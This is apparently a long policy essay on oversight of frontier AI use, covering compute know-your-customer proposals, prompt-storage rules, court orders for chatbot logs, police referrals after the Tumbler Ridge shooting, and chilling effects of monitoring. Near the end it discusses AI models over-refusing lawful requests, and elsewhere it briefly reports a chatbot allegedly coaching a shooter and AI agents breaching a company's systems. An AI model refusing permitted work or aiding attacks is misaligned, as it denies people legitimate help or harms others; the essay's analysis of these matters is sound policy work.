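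Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which many developers rent from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that these companies check their customers as banks do. They would keep records, identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a frontier model, and report high-risk customers to the government.

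One attraction was that a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a chip maker cannot take back a chip it has sold. Egan and Heim also wanted a "dynamic" threshold, which officials would adjust as the technology changed so that it covered frontier work and left most customers alone. That would avoid the mistake of 1972, as long as officials did adjust it.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that was narrower than Egan and Heim's scheme because it required identity checks only on foreign customers, but much broader because it generally covered them however little they rented. A student in Lagos who rented a small American server for her website would have had to identify herself under the rule, but not under Egan and Heim's scheme. Cloud companies would also have needed to work out which customers were foreign, so Americans could have expected some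 questions too.

The proposed rule would separately have required cloud companies to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks. Commerce could set the technical threshold later and revise it, which is closer to what Egan and Heim wanted.

Commerce does not appear to have finalised the rule. The AI reporting duty rested on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks rested on an older order, which Trump signed at the end of his first term, so Commerce could presumably revive them. No federal law has adopted Egan and Heim's scheme either.

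The US Commerce Department warned cloud companies in May 2025 that they might need an export licence if they knew a customer was training a model for weapons or military intelligence work in countries such as China. The warning gives cloud companies a reason to ask questions about some customers, but it doesn't require them to file regular reports. Federal identity checks for cloud customers have stalled, but OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced their own checks on AI users by contract.

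### Current federal proposals

The main federal texts on frontier AI impose their duties on developers. None of the five texts below appears to create a reporting duty for an ordinary hospital or law firm that uses a model.

| Text | Stage in early December 2026 | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, since revised | Developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents |
| MONITOR Act | Senate proposal | Developers get approval before releasing an advanced model |
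| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developers accept government evaluators and some liability for what their models do |
| Executive order of 2 June | In force | Developers may give the government early access, but do not have to |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation plan | Advocacy group's proposal | Developers disclose how they use AI to build new models |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in committee. The July version covered any organisation that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later "substantial modification", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). An organisation that heavily retrained a downloaded model might therefore become a developer under the act, much as an employer can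 become a provider under the EU's AI Act, though very few users will do anything on that scale.

Everyone else could still be affected. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the July version would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend or restrict a model. A hospital that relied on the model would lose it without any say, as Anthropic's customers did after the order of 12 June. An incident report about misuse might also have to describe what a customer had done.

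Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes both, along with a revised FRONTIER Act that sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator would approve each release and could perhaps require the developer to vet certain customers first. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Developers facing such claims would have good reason to keep more logs of what customers' AI agents did, and to ask customers to share the cost. The bill would place the duty on developers, but they could pass part of the work to users through contracts.

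The executive order of 2 June expressly rules out a licensing system. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* explains that developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before other trusted partners receive it. Developers can also work with officials to choose those partners. The order contains little about how a partner qualifies as trusted, so a small water company might never learn why a larger one got the model first. The attorney general must also prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but the order doesn't change what counts as a crime.

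The plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, comes closest to a reporting duty on use. It covers developers in their role as users of AI. If an engineer at OpenAI had a model design the experiments for its successor, the company would have to disclose that sort of work. The reason for the duty is specific to AI development, so the plan is not an obvious model for rules on banks or hospitals.

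### Would AI duties grow as banking's did?

Four things drove much of the growth in bank reporting, or kept it from reversing: a fixed threshold, punishment for reporting too little, new uses for the data, and the lack of an end date. These are present in AI to very different degrees, so AI reporting duties may not follow banking's path from a few serious cases to millions of unread reports.

Laws on developers often use fixed thresholds. Suppose a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million today and the price of computing halves every two years. After ten years the same run would cost about $3 million, and many more firms could cross the FRONTIER Act's threshold without any vote to include them. Their customers would still have no duty to report anything, because cheaper computing does not by itself extend a law about developers to users.

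Anthropic's 30-day storage rule is a closer match for the $10,000 cash threshold, because it directly affects customers and extends to future models. If Anthropic leaves its capability standard where it was in June 2026, its cheap everyday models will probably meet it within a few years. Inflation took far longer to widen the reach of the cash rule. Every model worth buying could then come with storage, even for a firm that only summarises leases. Anthropic can prevent this by raising the standard as AI improves, but it has not promised to.

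The penalties work differently for banks and AI users. A bank reports on somebody else and has legal protection when it does. An organisation in OpenAI's cybersecurity programme reports on itself without that protection, so it is more likely to report too little. Providers are more likely to report too much. If Congress fined a provider for every misuse it missed but not for wrongly suspecting a customer, the provider would soon over-report, as cautious banks do. The resemblance would be complete if providers, like banks, were also banned from telling the customer. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards currently send the warning to the customer.

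FinCEN's central database makes it easy to put reports to new uses. Agencies ran more than 63.9 million searches of it and related systems in the 2025 fiscal year, for work on tax, drugs, terrorism and much else. Nine federal agencies had agreements to download the data as of March 2023, and until June 2024 FinCEN's policy was to keep cash reports available indefinitely. A month of prompts can reveal far more about a person than fifty years of deposit slips, but nobody has a comparable central store of prompts. Separate providers or customers hold them, and a 30-day retention limit leaves less to reuse, though courts and police can still seek what exists.

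End dates have a mixed record of limiting reporting duties. FinCEN's border orders expire after about six months, but it has kept issuing new ones. Renewal did give it an occasion to raise the reporting threshold from $200 to $1,000, whereas the permanent $10,000 threshold has never been raised. Anthropic's storage rule has no end date, but its exemption for eligible customers is temporary. If the exemption lapsed and the company changed nothing else, the rule would cover those customers too.

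The prediction is weak for US law because Congress has not yet given ordinary AI users a reporting duty that could grow. It is more convincing for providers' own contracts, which already contain a fixed standard and an open-ended rule. But duties in contracts can also shrink much faster than those under the Bank Secrecy Act have. Anthropic loosened its storage rule in under three months, after customers objected and OpenAI offered an alternative. Bank customers cannot avoid the cash report by changing banks, and AI customers could not avoid prompt storage by changing providers if Congress required every provider to store prompts.

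They would also need a way to tell whether the storage was worthwhile. FinCEN and other agencies record who opens cash reports, which is the only reason GAO could show that most go unopened. Anthropic already logs each time its reviewers read a stored conversation, so it could publish how many they read and how often they found real misuse.

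## When stored records reach courts, police and other outsiders

A provider may store prompts only to catch attackers, but other people may want them for other reasons. For example, a newspaper suing over copyright and a husband going through a divorce could both request the same month of conversations. A judge deciding whether to order disclosure will mainly consider whether the records are relevant to the case and who has them. The provider can object that a request is too broad, but it cannot refuse a valid order just because it collected the text for safety.

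ZDR is the best protection, because a provider cannot hand over text it no longer has. Customer-held storage mostly changes who receives the demand. If a bank keeps its employees' conversations in its own cloud account, the other side in a lawsuit will probably send its subpoena to the bank, which at least knows about the demand and can object.

### Deposit slips and phone locations

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before searching someone's private papers. Under the third-party doctrine, people largely lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. Police can get it from the company with a subpoena, which is easier to obtain than a warrant.

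The leading case is *United States v. Miller* (1976). Federal agents suspected Mitch Miller of running an illegal whiskey distillery and used subpoenas to get his cheques, deposit slips and statements from two banks. The banks had kept copies because the Bank Secrecy Act required it. The Supreme Court held that these were the banks' business records and that Miller had taken the risk that a bank would pass them on, even if he had expected it to use the information only for a limited purpose.

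The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained 127 days of location records for Timothy Carpenter's phone, nearly 13,000 points, without a warrant. The Court held, five to four, that police generally need a warrant for a week or more of such records. It reasoned that the records reveal a great deal about a person's life and that phone owners do not truly volunteer them, because phones produce them automatically. The Court called its decision narrow and left *Miller* in place.

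Prompts resemble both kinds of record. A user types them deliberately, as Miller filled in his deposit slips, but a month of them may reveal more about her than a month of phone locations. Email is probably a better comparison. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court required a warrant for stored emails even though the email company could read them. The Supreme Court has not decided which of these rules applies to prompts.

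The question may not arise often if police get warrants anyway. Anthropic gives a search warrant as its example of a US demand for content. In the second half of 2025, it received two government demands for content, covering eight accounts, and provided data both times. It received another 20 demands for details such as names and email addresses, and provided data in seven cases. Anthropic tells the affected users unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency.

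### The New York Times and OpenAI's logs

The largest known demand for AI conversations came from The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days.

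The order covered people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, the Edu plan for universities, or API customers with ZDR, for whom OpenAI had no logs to keep.

OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. The company still had to keep the logs it had already saved, as well as new logs from certain accounts that the news organisations had identified. So a user who, in June 2025, deleted a conversation about her divorce could not assume it was gone.

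OpenAI next disputed how much it had to hand over. It had agreed to prepare a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, but wanted to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant conversations. It argued that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

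It made sense to include conversations that did not mention the news, because an expert judging how much ChatGPT competes with newspapers needs to know what else people use it for. The court also restricted who could see the sample. But removing names does not make every conversation anonymous, because someone asking for advice may describe her job, town and illness in a single paragraph. None of the users in the sample was a party to the lawsuit, and nobody asked them whether they objected.

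### United States v. Heppner

Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. FBI agents searched his home with a warrant and found about 31 documents recording these conversations, so the government did not need to ask Anthropic for them.

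His lawyers argued that the documents were privileged. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, rejected the claim for several reasons:

- Claude is not a lawyer.
- The conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect them, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities.
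- Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude, so he was not using it to obtain legal advice from them. Judge Rakoff thought this point was closer.

Work-product protection did not cover the documents either. It applies to material that a lawyer, or someone acting for the lawyer, prepares for litigation, and Heppner had acted on his own.

In a footnote, Rakoff wrote that if Heppner typed in anything his lawyers had told him, he gave up the privilege for that information too. This may be the most dangerous part of the ruling for ordinary clients, who could lose the privilege for the contents of a lawyer's email by pasting it into a chatbot to ask what it means.

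On confidentiality, Rakoff quoted Stein's ruling that ChatGPT users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to a company that keeps them in the normal course of business. This reasoning closely resembles *Miller*, but neither judge was deciding whether police need a warrant. Rakoff's confidentiality point seems weaker than his first one, because email companies also reserve rights to disclose messages, and lawyers and clients use email all the time. He wrote that Claude's not being a lawyer was enough to defeat the privilege claim, so another court could agree with the result without accepting that every consumer chatbot conversation lacks confidentiality.

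Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and ask whether a defendant would also lose the privilege by using an AI translator. The comparison works well for someone who needs help understanding her lawyer or explaining herself to him, but less well for Heppner, who was using Claude to work out a defence. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* supports Rakoff's ruling.

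A federal court in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco* on 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his ruling in court and a week before he published his reasons. The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, had used ChatGPT to prepare her case against her former employer. The court treated her ChatGPT material as her own work product and refused to make her hand it over. It reasoned that she kept the protection because using ChatGPT did not disclose anything to her opponent.

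AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* describes the two outcomes as opposite, but both could be right, because Warner was acting as her own lawyer, while Heppner was not acting on behalf of his lawyers. The combination is still odd, because a person who cannot afford a lawyer might get more protection for her chatbot conversations than someone who has hired a team of them.

Prompts that lawyers write themselves are more likely to be protected. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a 2024 copyright case, a federal judge in California treated prompts written by the authors' lawyers as work product. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), *Heppner* does not decide whether that is correct, or whether prompts are protected when a client uses AI at a lawyer's direction or when the tool is not open to the public. Rakoff suggested that a client who followed a lawyer's instructions might be able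 to claim the privilege.

### Lawyers, doctors and German criminal law

An American lawyer can reduce the risk fairly cheaply by using a business account whose contract forbids training on client data and restricts disclosure, with zero data retention (ZDR) if she can get it. If she wants a client to use AI, she should choose the tool and give the instruction in writing. She should also warn every client, preferably at the first meeting, not to discuss the case with a consumer chatbot. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that lawyers need a client's informed consent before putting confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter.

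US doctors need a special agreement with any company that handles patient records for them, and a personal ChatGPT account does not include one. The agreement limits what the company may do with the records, but a court can still order their disclosure in some cases. Patients who use a chatbot on their own have less protection. Federal courts recognise a privilege for what patients tell their psychotherapists, but patients probably cannot rely on it when they type the same things into a chatbot.

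Under section 203 of Germany's Criminal Code, doctors, lawyers and members of certain other professions can go to prison, normally for up to a year, if they reveal a client's secret without authority. Since 2017 the law has let them share secrets with outside service providers when the work requires it, but they must first bind the provider to secrecy. If they do not, and the provider reveals the secret, the professionals are themselves criminally liable.

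A German lawyer who follows these rules can use an outside provider without giving up confidentiality, whereas Rakoff held that Heppner lost it by sharing information with Anthropic. German criminal procedure also generally protects a lawyer's confidential files from seizure when such a provider holds them. But a US court may be able to order an American provider to produce the files, even from a server in Frankfurt.

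The 30-day storage rule makes compliance harder. Gosign's *Claude Mythos*, a German vendor's guide for professionals, concludes that they cannot use Mythos for client or patient data, whatever the contract says, because retention and sharing with Anthropic are compulsory. Gosign sells advice on such choices, and its guide does not mention the exemptions that Anthropic introduced in September. Few law firms could get Mythos anyway. An eligible firm can use Fable with zero data retention (ZDR), but it would still need the required promise of secrecy, and the exemption could end while the firm's cases are still open.

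### Tumbler Ridge and OpenAI's threshold

Providers also give information to the police on their own initiative. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI had to explain publicly why it had not done so. Police alleged that 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 before killing herself, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

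OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Employees reviewed it and banned her but did not contact the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, told the Canadian government that this was because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". After the shooting, OpenAI found that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

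O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria several months before the letter. Reviewers no longer expect a user to mention the target, method and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the June account. The company also promised Canada a direct point of contact for the police and better detection of people who return after a ban.

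In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, and *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) that it gave no baseline. If ChatGPT still has roughly 800 million weekly users, as it did in late 2025, that is about one referral for every four million users. This is far from mass reporting, but outsiders cannot tell how many of the people referred were dangerous. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), the company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which would be a good place to include that information.

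### Anthropic's "good faith" clause

The privacy policy Anthropic published in June also changed the wording on disclosure, and some readers thought this made it much easier for the company to give conversations to the police. The blog post *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026) stated that a "good faith belief" standard had replaced a subpoena requirement.

A side-by-side comparison by ConductAtlas shows that Anthropic's old policy already let it disclose personal data to authorities "to assist in investigations", and to third parties if it considered this necessary to protect anyone's health or safety. Anthropic did not promise in that policy to wait for a subpoena or a warrant.

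Under the new policy, Anthropic may share data with the police, other authorities or third parties if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to:

- comply with the law or an enforceable government request
- prevent serious harm to a person or to property
- detect, prevent or address fraud or other illegal activity
- enforce its terms, or protect the rights, property or safety of Anthropic, its users or others

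The new clause explicitly mentions law enforcement and damage to property, and "other illegal activity" could cover very minor offences. But the old clause ended with a general permission to disclose whatever the law allowed, so Anthropic does not seem to have gained much power, and the change mostly makes an existing power easier to see.

Like the policy's other changes, this one applies only to people on consumer plans. A business customer's contract governs disclosure of its data, so a business should read that contract before assuming it has more protection.

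The phrase "good faith" also appears in the Stored Communications Act, a US law from 1986. The act restricts when communications companies may volunteer the content of messages to the government, but allows it if a company believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. If the act covers chatbots, which is not settled, Anthropic could not use its privacy policy to give itself a general right to send conversations to the police.

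Anthropic voluntarily reported to police at least twice within six weeks, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). One report concerned a San Francisco user who had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa objects that Anthropic has not published a threshold for either report. Anthropic's regular report on government requests would not necessarily reveal such cases, because it counts only what authorities request.

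### What Canada may require

Canadian privacy law already allows companies to warn the authorities about a risk of significant harm but does not require them to, according to Q107's *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, responded to OpenAI's promises by calling for enforceable duties.

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill would require large chatbot services to interrupt a conversation if the user expressed an intention to seriously harm herself or someone else, and to direct her to a crisis service with a human available. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, would issue guidelines on when companies "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

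The text published by the Parliament of Canada therefore does not itself make such reports compulsory. But the guidelines would cover any content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will cause death or serious injury. The text does not mention imminence, so this threshold is lower than the one OpenAI used in June 2025. The government could also add measures for these emergencies by regulation, which might include compulsory reports. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises the decision to leave dozens of important issues to later regulations.

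The bill treats a conversation with a chatbot as less private than a message to a friend, since it exempts private messaging on social media from its duties but has no similar exemption for chatbots. It does not require companies to search conversations for harmful content. When a social media company tells a user what it did about flagged content, it must not mention a report to the police. This rule resembles the secrecy around suspicious activity reports in banking.

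None of this is law yet. The bill was still before a House of Commons committee on 5 December, and MediaPolicy.ca expects the committee to turn to amendments in the new year (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). In September, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general asked for a change to the Criminal Code. If the media reports are right, a duty to call the police would address only part of the problem, because ChatGPT should not have coached the shooter at all.

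### Should providers report threats to life?

The case for reporting is strong when a provider has good reason to think that someone may be killed. Even professions with strict duties of confidentiality make exceptions. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. It would be strange to give chatbot users more confidentiality than psychiatric patients get.

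In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had already invaded the user's privacy when its software scanned the conversations and its employees read them. Calling the police would have been a further intrusion, but a small one compared with the possible benefit. Nobody can know whether a call would have prevented the shooting.

However, a therapist has usually met the patient, while a reviewer at OpenAI may have only a few pages of text from a stranger. The stranger could be a novelist working on a murder scene, or a frightened teenager for whom the sudden arrival of armed police might be dangerous.

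A compulsory duty with lopsided penalties, like the one banks have, would make such mistakes more common. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy warns that it would also require companies to monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that fits poorly with Canada's constitutional rights. The Centre would prefer to require companies to design safer products, since a police report comes only when harm is already close. Zajko, one of the experts in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, cautions that policies made in response to a horrific crime may not prevent the next one.

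On balance, providers should report a credible threat to someone's life after a trained person has reviewed it, even if the user has not named a date. They should also publish how many people they report and how often the police find a real danger. A law can reasonably require a report once the reviewer finds the threat credible, as long as it doesn't punish honest mistakes about whether to report. This argument does not support everything in Anthropic's clause. Breaking the terms of service or admitting to a minor tax offence does not put anyone's life in immediate danger, and the police can ask a judge for a warrant.

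### Thieves and buyers

Outsiders can also obtain records by breaking into a provider's systems. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (eSecurity Planet, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, October 2026). The agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed that the intrusion had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said that it had not exposed any conversations and that Cathedral had overstated the risk.

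That is somewhat reassuring about the stored prompts, which Anthropic apparently kept separate from the systems Cathedral entered. But even a contact list can be sensitive. If it showed which employees of a power company deal with Anthropic, an attacker would know whom to send a fake login page.

Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October. Many users had discussed intimate matters in their chats, which the company now had a financial reason to sell. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of the chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, which still needed the court's approval. Character.AI said the buyer would receive user data, except for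 the accounts and data of people under 18.

Other companies' customers could face the same problem. Under both the old and new versions of its consumer privacy policy, Anthropic will disclose personal data as part of a merger or bankruptcy. US bankruptcy law puts extra conditions on a sale of personal data that would break the seller's privacy policy, so a clause like this can remove one of the few obstacles to a sale. A user who wants to keep her conversations from a future owner would do best to delete them while the company is still financially healthy, though a court may have ordered the company to keep them.

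## How monitoring affects users' freedom to work

Someone who expects a court, a manager or a company's future owner to read her conversations can protect herself by asking less. Researchers call it a chilling effect when people avoid lawful activity because somebody might observe, misread or punish it. The effect is hard to measure because nobody records the questions people decide not to ask.

### Reading and searching after the Snowden leaks

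In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency. The documents revealed a programme that collected data from Google, Microsoft and other internet companies. The programme was already several years old, so the leaks changed what people knew about the surveillance without changing how it was done. Researchers could therefore compare people's behaviour before and after the leaks.

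In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terrorism keywords on a US government monitoring list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the June 2013 leaks about NSA surveillance and another to the months after, and found a sudden drop of about 850,000 monthly views between the two lines, almost 30% of the total for May 2013.

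The results depended a good deal on the page on Hamas, whose views soared during two conflicts in Gaza, one early in the period and one near its end. Without that page, the drop was just under 20%. Excluding it changed the longer-term trend even more. With the page included, views kept rising slowly after the drop, but without it, they rose by about 30,000 a month before the drop and fell by about 33,000 a month after it.

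Penney also compared the 31 articles that raters found most sensitive with 25 articles about security agencies. Views of the sensitive articles fell by more than a quarter, while views of the others hardly moved, so a general decline in Wikipedia use probably doesn't explain the drop. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 is harder to rule out. It may have sent many people to articles on terrorism just before the leaks, in which case part of the drop was that interest fading.

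Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, studied searches for 282 terms in the United States and ten of its trading partners during 2013. Nearly 6,000 raters helped rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government or with a friend. Google's index of searches fell by roughly 10% for the terms rated most likely to bring trouble with the government. Outside the United States, people also searched less for personally embarrassing terms. Google publishes relative figures, which don't show how many searches disappeared. When an earlier version of the study came out, StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called it a "wild exaggeration" to say that Americans had stopped searching for such words.

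Many people do not seem to change their habits. Among German internet users, mistrust of how governments and companies process data rose by nine percentage points between 2011 and 2013, but only a minority said they had changed how they managed their own data.

These studies cover the general public, most of whom had no pressing need to read about dirty bombs. A terrorism analyst who needed the article for work would probably have opened it anyway. A survey of writers by the organisation PEN is closer to professional work. In November 2013, 28% of the members who responded said they had censored themselves because of the leaks, though worried writers had more reason to respond. Still, the Wikipedia readers apparently reacted to a distant agency that would almost certainly never contact them. Most people whose prompts a provider stores are in much the same position, though few of them have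 seen front-page news about that storage.

### People who know that others can see their AI use

More recent experiments deal with AI directly. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers to sort images. Each worker chose an answer, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then switch. An evaluator would help choose the best workers for a second job at double the pay. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they switched to the AI's answer.

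Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when switching was private and in 26.2% when the evaluator could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, or 27 more mistakes per thousand images. Telling them that the evaluator knew about their good track record did not help.

The workers' worry proved justified when Almog later had some of them rate each other. Following the AI three more times lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did, although the raters' pay depended only on accuracy. In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants relied less on AI when others could see them doing so, even though their earnings did not depend on what others thought.

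The freelancers feared seeming unsure of their own judgement rather than being flagged for safety reasons. Their task was also simple. Surgeons and lawyers have more to lose both by looking ignorant and by getting the answer wrong, so the effect on them could be larger or smaller.

Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, studied people in Korea who share AI accounts and can often read each other's chats, surveying 245 users and interviewing 36 people. Some reworded their prompts, deleted chats or moved personal questions to a free account of their own. One deleted everything, partly so that nobody would think "she doesn't even know this". Others left chats visible so that they would look diligent. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, and those who could see the chats were mostly relatives, friends or other people sharing the cost, so the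 study cannot show how common such behaviour is at work.

Cullen, Li and Li (2025) surveyed 1,039 American workers for *Labor as Capital*. All of them watched a video about what AI can do at work, but only some were told in it that employers can train AI systems on data from monitoring their staff. Among workers whose private messages or personal AI history contained useful job knowledge, those who were told this were about 6% less willing to share any of that knowledge with their employer. Their answers were hypothetical, and the paper is a preliminary draft.

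None of these researchers tested professionals who knew that a provider was storing their prompts to catch misuse. But Almog's freelancers were reacting to someone who could help decide whether they got their next job. This suggests that an employer who reads prompts will discourage users more than a stranger at Anthropic who does the same.

### What an employer can read

Employers can already read many of these conversations. Anthropic's Compliance API lets a company's security software collect information about how its staff use Claude. On the Enterprise plan, this includes chats, uploaded files and projects, according to Anthropic's *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools* (2026). A test version also covers sessions in Claude Code and Cowork, two products in which Claude carries out tasks, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*.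 On the developer platform, the API supplies records of events such as logins and file downloads, but no prompts or responses.

More than 100 security and compliance products work with it. One archives conversations for investment firms that must keep records for US regulators. Several scan chats for patient data or passwords. Forcepoint's product imports past activity as soon as a company connects it, so an employee could find that it covers questions she asked months before her employer bought the product.

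Organizations have good reasons for much of this monitoring. A hospital needs to know if someone is pasting patients' files into a chat, and a broker that keeps no records may be breaking the law. The case for monitoring is weaker when the aim is to make people work harder. Daniel Ravid of the University of New Mexico told Scientific American that there is "very little evidence" that monitoring on its own improves performance. Still, in a 2024 OECD survey cited by Cullen and colleagues, about 90% of US firms monitored their workers in some way, and 55% monitored the content of their communications.

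The way AI use is monitored can increase an organisation's autonomy while reducing its employees' autonomy. A bank that holds its own AI records, for example, depends less on its supplier, but its analysts may be more exposed to scrutiny by their managers. The bank also consented to the arrangement, since it negotiated the contract and could have refused it, but the analysts whose prompts are stored probably had no say in it.

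European employees have some protection against monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had fired an engineer after reading private messages he sent from a work account. The European Court of Human Rights held that the Romanian courts had not properly protected his privacy. It said they should have asked, among other things, whether the employer had warned him, how much it had read and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. In Germany, an employer generally needs the agreement of its works council, which represents the staff, before it introduces technology that can monitor them. American employers usually face fewer restrictions.

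### The case against these duties, step by step

A critic could argue as follows:

1. Professionals need to explore sensitive, half-formed and mistaken ideas.
2. Being watched discourages them from doing this.
3. The discouragement falls on lawful work.
4. Milder measures would prevent misuse about as well.

If the first three steps are right, the duties reduce users' autonomy. The critic needs the fourth to show that the loss is unjustified.

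Some work involves thoughts that people would rather keep private. A defence lawyer has to consider whether her client is lying, and a doctor may want to check a dose that she feels she should know by heart. But some professionals do their jobs well while being recorded. Airlines record what pilots say in the cockpit, and pilots accept this partly because strict rules limit who may listen and when. A month of prompts to an AI can expose much more of someone's reasoning than a cockpit recording does, often with looser rules about who may read it.

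The evidence broadly supports the second step, but the measured effects are modest and depend on people knowing they are monitored and having something to fear from whoever monitors them. Even for pathogen rules, which have a long history, the effects can't be cleanly measured because research funding changed at the same time.

The numbers support the critic on the third step. The bank in the earlier example has 10,000 users and five misused accounts. If monitoring discourages 2% of the honest users from asking one useful question a month, the bank loses about 200 questions a month, while the monitoring can deter at most five misusers. One prevented theft could easily be worth more than 200 unasked questions, so this comparison doesn't settle the matter. But most of the lost questions would probably come from people whose lawful work looks suspicious, such as security testers and virologists,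 who also do the most to prevent attacks and outbreaks.

The fourth step depends on the duty. Milder measures are available for ordinary office work. Since September, Anthropic has let eligible companies use Fable without having their prompts stored, so it evidently thinks it can do without those prompts for a while. An organisation can also run a model on its own computers. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court has been moving towards an internal model since 2021, according to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026).

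A milder measure is much harder to find for someone who wants a working exploit. A security tester and a thief can send identical prompts, and a thief will lie if a form asks whether he is a tester. Some check on who is asking therefore seems unavoidable if the provider is going to help testers at all. The critic has a good case against storing the prompts of every law firm that summarises leases, but not against vetting people who want help with attacks.

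### Does vetting add freedom?

Supporters of vetting can reply that the critic compares monitored access with unmonitored access, when the alternative is often no access. Penney, and separately Marthews and Tucker, measured what happened when people learned that someone was watching an activity already open to them. But AI systems often refuse requests from penetration testers who lack vetted access.

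Suppose a user has 100 lawful questions a month, and the general model refuses 60 of them. She chooses to apply for vetted access. Once she has it, the monitoring makes her hold back ten questions and the model refuses another ten, so she gets 80 answers instead of 40. She would be better off even if the chilling effect were far larger than the one Penney found.

This reply is strong for vetted access but much weaker for the storage rule, because the law firm was already getting answers to its questions about leases. The firm did gain a more capable model and was free to stay on an older one, as Anthropic could point out, but the older model will not stay competitive for long.

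The reply also treats the 60 refusals as fixed, although the provider is responsible for them. If the provider made its general model refuse 80 questions, vetting would appear to add 60 answers instead of 40, but the tester would be no better off.

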